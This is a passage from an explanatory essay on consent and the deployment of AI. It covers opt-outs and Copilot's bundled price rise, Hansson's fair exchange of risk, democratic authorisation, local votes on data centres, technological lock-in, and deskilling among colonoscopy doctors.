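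Still, all five AI developers in the sample (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google for Gemini and Meta for Llama) were among those without a clear link on the homepage. Kraczon and Sherman also criticise OpenAI for not saying plainly that it may already have collected a person's information to train its models and will not remove that information. A company can therefore offer an opt-out that gives people very little power to withdraw.

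### Does adding AI without asking wrong the user?

A person can wrong someone without harming them. If someone borrows a neighbour's bicycle without asking and returns it with the tyres pumped up, the neighbour is unharmed but can still fairly complain. The argument that companies wrong users by adding AI without asking relies on this distinction, so it does not depend on the AI being bad.

1. People are entitled to control certain things, including their devices, their private information and their money, and others need valid consent to use or change them.
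2. Some AI features use or change one of these things.
3. Consent is valid only if it is informed, voluntary, specific and open to withdrawal. Silence counts as consent only if the person knew that she could object, and could do so easily and at a bearable cost.
4. Companies sometimes add such features without express consent, when users' silence does not meet that standard.
5. Nothing else makes consent unnecessary in those cases.

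Therefore, in those cases, the companies wrong their users.

The conclusion covers only some AI features added without asking. It applies to software that reads people's messages to summarise them, and to a renewal that charges for an assistant. It does not apply to a Firefox button that does nothing until someone clicks it, no matter how many users switch it off, because the button barely uses anything of theirs. Microsoft's Australian emails are good evidence that silence sometimes does not meet the standard. The most contested claim is that nothing else makes consent unnecessary, and the main objections all relate to it in some way.

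#### Products change all the time

Companies move menus, redesign icons and fix security holes without asking, and few people think this wrongs anyone. Spam filters and spellcheckers arrived in much the same way. Microsoft makes this argument in its defence, describing Copilot as an umbrella brand for features that keep evolving. It also says that, apart from currency adjustments, it had not raised the Australian price of either plan since introducing them in about 2013 and 2014.

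Much of this is right. Moving a menu takes nothing that the user is entitled to control, and a price rise on its own requires only clear notice, since she can decline to renew. A company can't be required to ask just because a feature uses AI, or it would have to ask before adding a spam filter. Whether it needs to ask depends on whether the feature takes her money or uses her information in a way she did not agree to. By subscribing, she accepts some future changes in advance, and these plainly include better versions of Word. It is harder to argue that she accepted an assistant that comes with a 45% price rise, particularly when Microsoft was still offering a plan without it.

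A better version of the objection rests on ownership. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must obey certain rules. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains that a visitor who walks in to enjoy herself is typically not undertaking an obligation to obey them, which counts against treating continued use as agreement. But a company could answer that the rules may bind visitors anyway, because whoever runs the park is entitled to set them. Google can argue something similar about the AI paragraphs on its own search page, and this seems a good answer for what a company displays on its own website. It is weaker for a phone that somebody has bought, or for a subscription partway through its term. In Britain, Microsoft first added Copilot to existing plans mid-term at no extra charge, and raised the price at renewal.

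#### Users can leave

The case for treating continued use as consent is strongest when leaving is easy and there is somewhere else to go. Changing search engine takes a minute, and a person who knows that her search engine has added AI, knows of one that has not, and stays anyway has accepted much of the change. Most software is easier to leave than the ship in Hume's example, whose passenger was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. The case is weaker if every comparable product has made the same change, or if leaving means losing touch with friends or giving up years of files.

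In the Australian case, Microsoft also showed the cheaper plan only to subscribers who had started to cancel. People prepared to give up Word could therefore keep it at the old price, while those who wanted to stay paid more. Users who depend most on a product have the least protection if they can protect themselves only by being willing to lose it.

#### A default can be good for people

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for choosing defaults on people's behalf, notably in *Nudge* (2008). A school cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what children eat, so whoever arranges it might as well help them eat well. Software also needs default settings. Thaler and Sunstein argue that designers should pick the default that leaves people better off by their own judgment, and should keep it easy to choose differently.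 The standard example of success is automatic pension enrolment, which left far more employees saving at the company Madrian and Shea studied.

This does not show that people consented. It offers a different justification, that the default serves them, and so it challenges the claim that nothing else makes consent unnecessary. How far it succeeds depends on numbers. Suppose that a share *q* of the people who never change a setting would want the feature, that each of them gains *b* from having it on, and that each of the others loses *h*. Turning it on by default does more good than harm to this group when

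*qb* > (1 − *q*)*h*, or equivalently *q* > *h*/(*b* + *h*).

If each person who wants a feature gains as much from having it on by default as each other person loses, the default helps users overall when more than half want it. If the loss is four times the gain, more than 80% have to want it. On the Personal plan, if Copilot is worth A$75 a year to subscribers who want it and nothing to the rest, the first group gains A$25 after paying the extra A$50, and everyone else loses A$50. The default then helps subscribers overall only if more than two thirds want Copilot.

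Even a default that does more good than harm leaves a minority worse off, which is why Thaler and Sunstein insist that opting out should be easy. They also think that whoever sets a default should be willing to defend it in public. Microsoft did badly on both counts in Australia, since its emails didn't mention the way to opt out and it later said that it should have been clearer. It also matters whether the party setting the default profits from it. An employer that matches pension contributions has to contribute when it enrols staff, whereas a software company that switches on a paid feature collects the money.

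The argument from good defaults is convincing, though, for features that impose little burden and have an obvious off switch. Image descriptions in PDFs, for example, help blind readers, some of whom would have trouble finding the setting if the feature were off by default, and they inconvenience everyone else very little.

Thaler and Sunstein also discuss requiring people to choose, which the Firefox experiment would do with its third group. To get real answers, a company would have to ask rarely, and only about features that charge people or do something new with their information.

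## Whether a society can consent on behalf of its members

A company can ask its customers before it adds AI to their software, but it can't easily ask people who aren't customers, such as a passer-by in front of camera glasses or a household on the same grid as a data centre. Often it doesn't know who they are. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clicks to Consensus* that data about one person often reveals something about others, so one person's permission can expose people who never gave theirs. Electricity is harder still, because nobody can refuse a data centre only for herself.

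### The veto problem

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that allowing a risk only if everyone who would bear it agrees would create "a society of stalemates". Each extra car in a town slightly raises everyone's chance of dying in an accident, so any resident could forbid all the others to drive. The drivers could forbid her to heat her house with coal, because the smoke harms their health.

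Unanimous agreement is hard to get in a large group, even for a popular proposal. If each of *n* people would agree with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is *pⁿ*. Suppose each resident of a town is 99.9% likely to accept a proposal. Everyone accepts it about 37% of the time in a town of 1,000, and about once in 22,000 attempts in a town of 10,000. Real people influence each other, which may make unanimity more likely, but anyone who knows that her agreement is required can also hold out for money.

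Requiring unanimous consent also favours existing practice. A hospital that declines to use AI for reading scans may miss tumours that the software would have found, so refusing the software puts patients at risk too. If patients can veto both using the software and doing without it, the hospital may be left with no permitted option. Hansson concludes that actual consent is not much help in choosing between options that all carry some risk.

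### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson keeps the idea behind the veto, that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. But he thinks other considerations can override this right, and he asks which ones.

Risk analysts usually consider a risk acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Hansson tests this with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released, so sending him in minimises the total risk. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

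Hansson then looks for a rule that protects individuals without ruling out ordinary activities. Requiring each activity to benefit everyone it endangers would end road traffic, since a stranger's driving does nothing for the pedestrian he might hit. Letting people exchange the same risk solves that case, because she accepts the danger from his car in return for his accepting the danger from hers. Hansson also lets people exchange different risks, as when someone lives beside a factory whose product she never buys and buys things from a factory that pollutes another neighbourhood. But he requires these exchanges to be fair, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. On his final criterion, people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to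 her advantage.

The criterion separates cases that the veto treats alike. A man who uses chatbots every day and lives near a data centre has a weak complaint about its faint hum, provided that people elsewhere put up with comparable nuisances for him. A benefit claimant has a stronger complaint if an agency uses AI to look for fraud, because she bears the risk of a false accusation and most of the savings go to other people. The agency could improve the exchange by paying honest claimants faster and correcting mistakes quickly.

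Hansson presents the criterion as preliminary, and he doesn't settle what "to her advantage" compares the system with, which matters a great deal for AI. Almost any technology passes if the alternative is living outside society, but many fail if the alternative is the same society without that technology. Somebody also has to judge whether the system is fair, and the people who profit from a deployment are a poor choice. A person doesn't consent to a system by benefiting from it, so Hansson has described when others may act without her consent.

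### What people would reasonably accept

Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree if they could ask her. Some philosophers extend this hypothetical consent to whole societies. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Similarly, one could ask whether people would accept a fraud-detection system if they did not know whether they would be taxpayers, honest claimants or people falsely accused.

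Hansson objects that people who don't know their position in society can still disagree about how to treat risk. Suppose the system saves everyone £20 a year and falsely accuses one person in 10,000, at a cost to that person of £50,000. Someone who goes by averages expects to lose £5 and gain £20, and accepts. Someone who judges a policy by its worst outcome, as Rawls thought people would when choosing the basic principles of a society, rejects it. The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that people would go by the average. Both views are reasonable, so asking what reasonable people would accept does not give a single answer.

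The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a more basic objection, that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If claimants would agree to the system because it is fair, its fairness justifies it, and their imagined agreement adds nothing. A doctor treating an unconscious patient is at least guessing what a particular person would want, and the patient's family can correct him, as can the patient when she wakes up. Members of the public can answer for themselves, so a company that claims its users would have agreed could usually have asked them, as Microsoft could have asked its Australian subscribers.

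### Decisions by a legitimate procedure

Collective authorisation avoids giving each person a veto because a legitimate public procedure binds even those who disagree. They have had a say, and they can try to reverse the decision later.

A system that works well can still lack authorisation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that the companies behind search engines and social networks already exercise something like public power, though no public body gave it to them. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about users' posts much as a court would. This can make the decisions fairer, but in Abiri's view it can't justify Meta's power to make them. He wants rules made in institutions that people already recognise as authoritative, explanations they can follow, and a real chance to challenge decisions.

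Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, meaning that the people subject to power believe it is rightful. Legitimacy in this sense can be measured, but people can accept an unfair procedure out of habit, so a legitimate procedure must also deserve their acceptance.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines why the values developers build into AI should be decided democratically. One argument is that large groups decide well. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the correct option, a majority becomes almost certain to pick it as the number of voters grows. With voters who are right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if voters are right only 45% of the time, these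 figures become the chances of a wrong decision. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, and voters in a small town who all read the same campaign leaflets do not.

The other main argument, which doesn't depend on results, is that where people reasonably disagree about values, a democratic decision may justify coercion that would be illegitimate if a company or a panel of experts imposed it. Steingrüber and Baum find this argument promising but think its defenders still have to show that AI coerces anyone. Someone who ignores a chatbot button in her browser clearly isn't coerced, but a claimant whose only benefits agency uses AI plausibly is. The case for public authorisation is therefore strongest where people can't go elsewhere.

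Elections are a clumsy way to authorise a deployment, since voters choose between parties on dozens of issues. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" of randomly selected people with roughly the same demographic mix as the population. The members would hear from different sides and then decide whether to consent to a use of data, and on what conditions. Ireland has used similar assemblies for questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. An assembly could be much better informed than someone clicking through a cookie notice, but its members have no authority over everyone else unless a public body gives it to them. Organisers could also invite people to take part but give them no real power, which Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) call "participation-washing" in *Position*, a paper arguing for a public right to shape AI.

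The most serious objection is that a majority can take the benefits of a decision and leave the risks to the people it outvoted. A city can vote to put a data centre in its smallest district, and a country can vote to test fraud software on its poorest residents. Both decisions could follow the correct procedure and still fail Hansson's test for this reason.

### A technology as an experiment on society

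Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, tries to protect that minority. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Anyone who introduces one is in effect running an experiment on society. Chatbots are no longer new, but nobody yet knows how doing schoolwork with them for ten years affects people as adults.

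Medical researchers need each participant's informed consent, and van de Poel explains why that requirement doesn't carry over to new technologies. It is hard to identify everyone a technology affects, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto. The information a sensible person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. He therefore adapted the requirements of three codes of research ethics, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule, into 16 conditions.

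| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions, in plainer words |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the effects and protect privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain the risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
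| Respecting autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

Democratic approval replaces individual consent here. Van de Poel worries that approval alone could lead to a tyranny of the majority, so he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice. These conditions make it harder for a city to justify choosing the smallest district, since the residents would need a say and a fair share of the benefits.

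The framework helps identify what went wrong in a particular case. Meta launched Muse Image, its image generator, without democratic approval, but it was able and willing to stop, so the episode ended within a week.

The weak point is the right to withdraw. A participant in a drug trial can stop taking the pills, but a data centre's neighbour can withdraw only by moving house or having it shut down, and a right to shut it down would again be a veto. Van de Poel can reply that his conditions are obligations that stronger reasons may override, and he says they aren't a checklist. But he assigns them no weights, so an agency determined to go ahead could discuss all 16 conditions and override the inconvenient ones. He leaves the weighing to public debate. The conditions are therefore better used as questions that a legitimate body should make a deployer answer than as a replacement for that body.

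### When everyone uses something that many would rather not exist

An experiment on social media suggests that many students who open TikTok every day do not want it to exist. Collective consent may therefore matter even for products that people choose freely.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, recruited more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked TikTok users, and separately Instagram users, how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. Under their method, a participant states the smallest payment she would accept, and she gets a randomly set offer if it is at least that high. She does best by answering honestly, because overstating the figure can only make her miss a deal she wanted, and understating it can commit her to one she did not want.

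The students first said how much they would have to be paid to quit while everyone else stayed. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to quit for money. Finally, they considered a deactivation for all participants, including themselves, and could either demand payment or give up money to make it happen. The researchers told them that the deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of the students at their university signed up.

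| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to quit when the others were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, that the average for TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when they include students who don't use it.

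The researchers call this a product market trap. The average user would pay $24 to live in a world without TikTok, so if that world is worth zero to her, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24. She would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth about −$79. She therefore stays, though she would prefer a world without TikTok. When the researchers asked users with this preference why they were still on the platforms, the most common answer was a fear of missing out.

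The sample limits how far these figures apply. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one chose to join the deactivation study, and people willing to consider a month without TikTok may like it less than others do. Students also thought the mass Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening. But those who thought it more likely disliked the platform's existence more, so doubt probably didn't inflate the result. General hostility to phones or technology companies doesn't explain the result either, because in an identical experiment on map apps, people were better off with the apps than without them.

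A trap is a good reason to decide collectively, since no user can get out of it alone. But the Instagram column shows that the result can depend on how the group decides. Only 46% of users would pay for everyone to quit, so a vote among users would probably keep Instagram. However, adding up what users would pay to remove or keep it favors removing it, by an average of $6 per user, because those who wanted it gone felt more strongly than those who wanted to keep it.

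A collective decision also works only if enough people comply with it. Australia banned social media for younger teenagers, and *Why Bans Fail* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago's BFI, reports that roughly one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. About two thirds would have had to comply before teenagers thought it worthwhile, so most of them still had reason to stay on social media because their peers were there.

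No equivalent experiment on AI seems to have been published. In the closest study, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. The researchers also told about half of the 993 parents in the main experiment about a trial in which students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later did nearly 20% worse on a reasoning test taken without it. Those parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects, but they would pay about as much as before. However, 57% of them would prefer that no student was allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

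This suggests the start of a trap but doesn't establish one, because the researchers didn't ask parents to put a price on every student giving up AI. Parents could say yes to a ban without paying anything, and their answers don't show how strongly those who disagreed wanted to keep AI. The finding also concerns schools, where pupils compete for grades, and it is unknown whether office workers are in the same position. The experiment on students could be repeated with office workers almost unchanged, by pricing a month without a chatbot first for one worker and then for the whole firm.

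AI could also trap a society even if nobody fears missing out. In the theoretical model of *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), each person gains by using generative AI, but the web fills up with its output, and later systems trained on that output become less accurate and less varied, which can leave everyone worse off. The result depends on how much unfiltered AI output developers use for training, which cannot be determined from the model.

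### A demand for public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. They want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably.

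Requiring strong public support before development amounts to an opt-in for society as a whole, since developers may not proceed while the public does nothing. It doesn't give each person a veto, because strong support can fall well short of unanimity. Requiring scientific agreement as well is sensible, because public support means little if people have no reliable account of the danger.

But the signatories don't define the public or say how strong its support must be. Opinion polls, a referendum or a vote in a legislature could each show buy-in, and they could easily disagree. Which country's public counts matters even more. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if an American company built superintelligence with the approval of American voters, nearly everyone it put at risk would have had no say. There is no procedure for a worldwide vote. A treaty would come closest,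 though some of the governments signing it would not have been elected.

For now the vagueness makes little practical difference, at least in the United States, where most people already think AI is developing too fast. But if opinion shifted, the lack of an agreed threshold would let developers point to one favourable poll and let opponents keep asking for more support, which would bring the veto back.

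### Forty-one local votes

Local votes on data centres have clearer rules. Americans in ten states decided 41 of them on 3 November 2026, and Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* that all but one went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 votes that went against the industry, voters must have rejected measures that favoured data centres.

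Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, found that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Trapnell lists five others that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three, apparently because they classify some measures differently. Measures get on the ballot where opponents have organised, so the 40 wins don't measure national opinion. Still, Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

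The effect of such a vote depends on the question. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracked bans, limits on power use, referendums on the zoning of particular sites, votes on agreements with developers and advisory questions. A ban binds the town, but officials may ignore an advisory vote. A zoning referendum may block a data centre on one site but leave other sites open. Residents of a town that bans data centres still get AI summaries in their search results, because the summaries are computed elsewhere.

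Nearly all these votes withheld permission. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments, including data centres. That left the decision with whoever had it before, so it was not exactly a vote for a data centre. The results show that local people can refuse collectively, but we can learn very little from them about what an informed public "yes" to AI would look like.

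The votes also left out many of the people affected. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results partly to anger over utility costs and pollution, which also affect people outside the town. A family in the next town may pay higher bills because of a data centre it had no vote on. A vote against a data centre can also mean that construction workers lose jobs or a landowner loses a sale, even if they live outside the town and could not vote.

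A company that loses a vote in one town can look for a site in another, and it needs only one town to say yes. That town may well be too poor to turn down the tax revenue, or have nobody organising a campaign. Mahoney notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting this battle for years before the midterms. Even if each town's refusal is reasonable, together the refusals can push data centres towards the people least able to refuse, which is the kind of unfair exchange Hansson wants to rule out.

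Residents of a town that refuses a data centre may still use chatbots every day. By Hansson's criterion, they can fairly ask others to host the data centres only if they carry some comparable burden in return. They could answer that nobody offered them a fair exchange, since the company keeps most of the profit while people living nearby put up with the noise.

A statewide vote would include everyone who shares the utility, but it would also let cities outvote the rural places where companies want to build. Dividing the decision would make it less likely that customers are left out or rural towns are overruled. The state could decide who pays for the extra power, since that affects every customer, while the town keeps the right to refuse the building.

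## Why AI systems become hard to remove

A town can turn down a data centre cheaply while it is still a plan. After an AI system has been running for a few years, people may have to spend or lose so much to leave it that they stay even though they would prefer something else. Economists call this lock-in. Their term for what a user must spend or lose to change systems is switching cost.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to process claims and would be £50,000 a year better off with human caseworkers, but recruiting and training them would cost £400,000. Over five years the office would gain only £250,000 by switching, so it keeps the AI. But claimants whom the AI wrongly flags may together lose far more than £50,000 a year, and the office doesn't count their losses unless someone makes it pay for them.

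The switching cost also depends on whether another AI system or people take over the task. An office may need little more than new software and a period of testing to switch to another AI system (replacement), but it needs staff who can do the task to return it to people (removal).

### Arthur's model

Chance can lock a whole market into one technology, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had worked out the mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must immediately choose whichever of two technologies is worth more at that moment and keep it. Each technology becomes more valuable as more buyers choose it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

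Suppose the buyers are offices choosing between an AI-run process and a human-run one for answering letters. A type R office values the AI-run process at 10 and the human-run one at 8, and a type S office values them at 8 and 10. Each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value. More users might help the AI-run process because its supplier fixes faults sooner, and the human-run process because more people train for the job. If *a* offices have chosen AI and *h* have chosen people, then

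type R compares 10 + *a* with 8 + *h*, and type S compares 8 + *a* with 10 + *h*.

Type S prefers AI when *a* − *h* is more than 2, that is, when AI leads by at least 3. Likewise, type R prefers people once the human-run process leads by 3. The table shows the values when no office has yet chosen the human-run process.

| Offices that have chosen AI | Type R: AI / people | Type S: AI / people |
|---|---|---|
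| 0 | 10 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
| 1 | 11 / 8 | 9 / 10 |
| 2 | 12 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| 3 | 13 / 8 | 11 / 10 |

Each office follows its own preference until one option leads by 3, assuming that it also does so when the two are tied. After that, both types of office choose the leader, and every new adopter increases the lead.

If the two types are equally common, each new office raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability, until the lead reaches 3 in one direction. Each option wins half the time, after nine offices on average. The earliest arrivals matter most. If the first office is type R, the AI-run process wins two times in three, and if the second is also type R, it wins five times in six. If the first three are all type R, every later office chooses AI, even if all of them are type S.

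The more popular option can also lose. The formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, gives AI about a 23% chance of taking over if 60% of offices prefer the human-run process.

Changing the outcome gets more expensive with every office that adopts AI. When AI leads by 3 offices, a subsidy worth slightly more than 1 would be enough for the next type S office to choose people. When AI leads by 10, the subsidy would have to be worth more than 8 for a type S office and more than 12 for a type R office. Arthur concluded that small taxes or subsidies cannot shift a market after lock-in.

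So far, neither option has been better for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, all buyers have the same preferences. The first technology starts at a value of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while the second starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. Each buyer chooses the first because it is currently worth more, so nobody adopts the second. After 90 adoptions, the second would have been worth 31, compared with 19 for the first.

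The model is simple, and some of its assumptions fit AI badly. Offices can usually wait before choosing, and the gains from extra users may level off. A hospital probably benefits when a hundred others test its software, but much less when the number rises from 10,000 to 10,100. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if the gains level off.

### The typewriter dispute

In theory, a market can settle on the worse technology, but that doesn't show that it often happens. Economists have argued about this mainly using the example of the QWERTY keyboard.

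David (1985) argues in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the QWERTY keyboard layout won largely by accident. The American printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys on his typewriter by trial and error to stop the metal arms from jamming. Later machines avoided jams in other ways, and some had more sensible layouts. But touch typing, a faster method that emerged in the late 1880s, was designed for QWERTY from the start. Offices then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, and typists had a reason to learn the layout that most offices had. Rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily learn a new layout.

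David thought the industry had chosen the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's keyboard layout typed fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their article published in Reason, discusses a Navy report on Dvorak's keyboard layout. The Navy retrained 14 typists on the layout, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four, which hid much of the QWERTY group's progress. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout,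 and one expert reported that he ran the experiment himself.

A better test, done for the US government in the 1950s, favored QWERTY. Ten typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the belief that QWERTY is inefficient a misconception.

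Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won through typing lessons. Both sides could therefore be partly right, since QWERTY may have won by accident and still be about as good as its rivals.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that harmful lock-in lasts. According to Puffert, they argue that whoever owns a better technology can sell it below cost to early buyers and recover the money later. If nobody does this because switching would cost more than it gained, keeping the existing technology is the best option available. They would call lock-in a market failure only if people failed to reach a better outcome that they could foresee and that was worth the cost, and they knew of no proven case. Puffert replies that people choosing a new technology usually can't foresee how good each option will become. David, in *Path dependence, its critics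 and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argues that the policy implications of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones, are subtler than its critics assume.

Long use alone is poor evidence that an AI system is good or that keeping it is a mistake. A hospital may keep its software for ten years because nothing better exists, because switching to something better isn't worth the cost, or because all hospitals would gain by switching together but none wants to go first. Anyone who thinks the hospital made a mistake has to show that an alternative would be better even after the cost of switching.

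Selling below cost also helps less with removing an AI system than with replacing it. A company with a better AI product can sell it at a loss to win customers from a worse one. But nobody owns the human-run process, so nobody can expect to recover the money spent keeping it going until it becomes competitive.

### Work rebuilt around a system

Once an institution starts to use an AI system, its staff write new procedures, connect the software to their databases and adapt it to their needs. This work makes the system more useful, but much of it is lost if the institution stops using the system.

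On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies like these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

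"Years" is a forecast by politicians who want early restrictions. The chairs are also mainly describing a switch from one model to another, since the companies would presumably move to American models. Returning the work to people would probably take longer. Because the weights are open, the companies can run their own copies and don't depend on a supplier that could raise the price or withdraw the model. But they would still have to adapt and test another model, so open weights remove only part of the switching cost.

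Contracts and certification can make an AI system harder to remove. An office that has paid for three years of a service may get nothing back if it leaves after one, and a hospital may need fresh approval before it can use another system. The US military had come to depend on Anthropic's Claude before it set out to remove the system in 2026. Certification isn't always an obstacle. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed an expert on waste-sorting robots who said that no standard covered the accuracy of the AI. A recycling plant could presumably change that part of its system without seeking approval.

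### Staff who have left

The same expert said that some recycling companies compare the robots' price with the cost of human labour and buy them if they will pay for themselves in less than about two years. Schön and colleagues interviewed only six people, two of them about recycling, so this may not be typical. But wherever the saving comes from employing fewer people, a plant that achieves it no longer has the workers it would need if it removed the robots.

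A plant that replaces workers with AI may find it difficult to hire them back if other plants have done the same. David noted that employers had little reason to teach typing, because a trained typist could take her skill to another firm. If AI takes over a job across a whole industry, each employer would likewise prefer someone else to keep training people for it. As courses close and experienced workers retire, even an employer that never adopted AI finds it harder to recruit. This is Arthur's mechanism in reverse, with the human-run process losing value as other users leave it.

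### Skill that fades

Even workers who keep their jobs may lose the skills they would need if the AI were removed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor used it.

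One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a relative fall of about 21%. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to draw their attention to growths.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. They found adenomas in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, also below the earlier rate, so the patients may have differed too. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect may be small. Three months is too short to show whether the skill comes back.

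How people use AI seems to matter. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues told parents about the poor results of students with unrestricted chatbot access, who could ask for answers. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students whose version of GPT-4 gave hints but not answers did no worse than other students on later exams without it.

### A model of irreversible dependency

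Park and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which a moderate loss of skill can turn into a collapse. Let *H* be people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of the work that they delegate to AI. Skill changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part of the equation is learning, which is faster when people already have some skill and still do much of the work themselves. The term *ε*, set at 0.01, lets them relearn from zero skill. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a separate equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own and when others delegate. Delegation therefore reduces skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and encourages more delegation.

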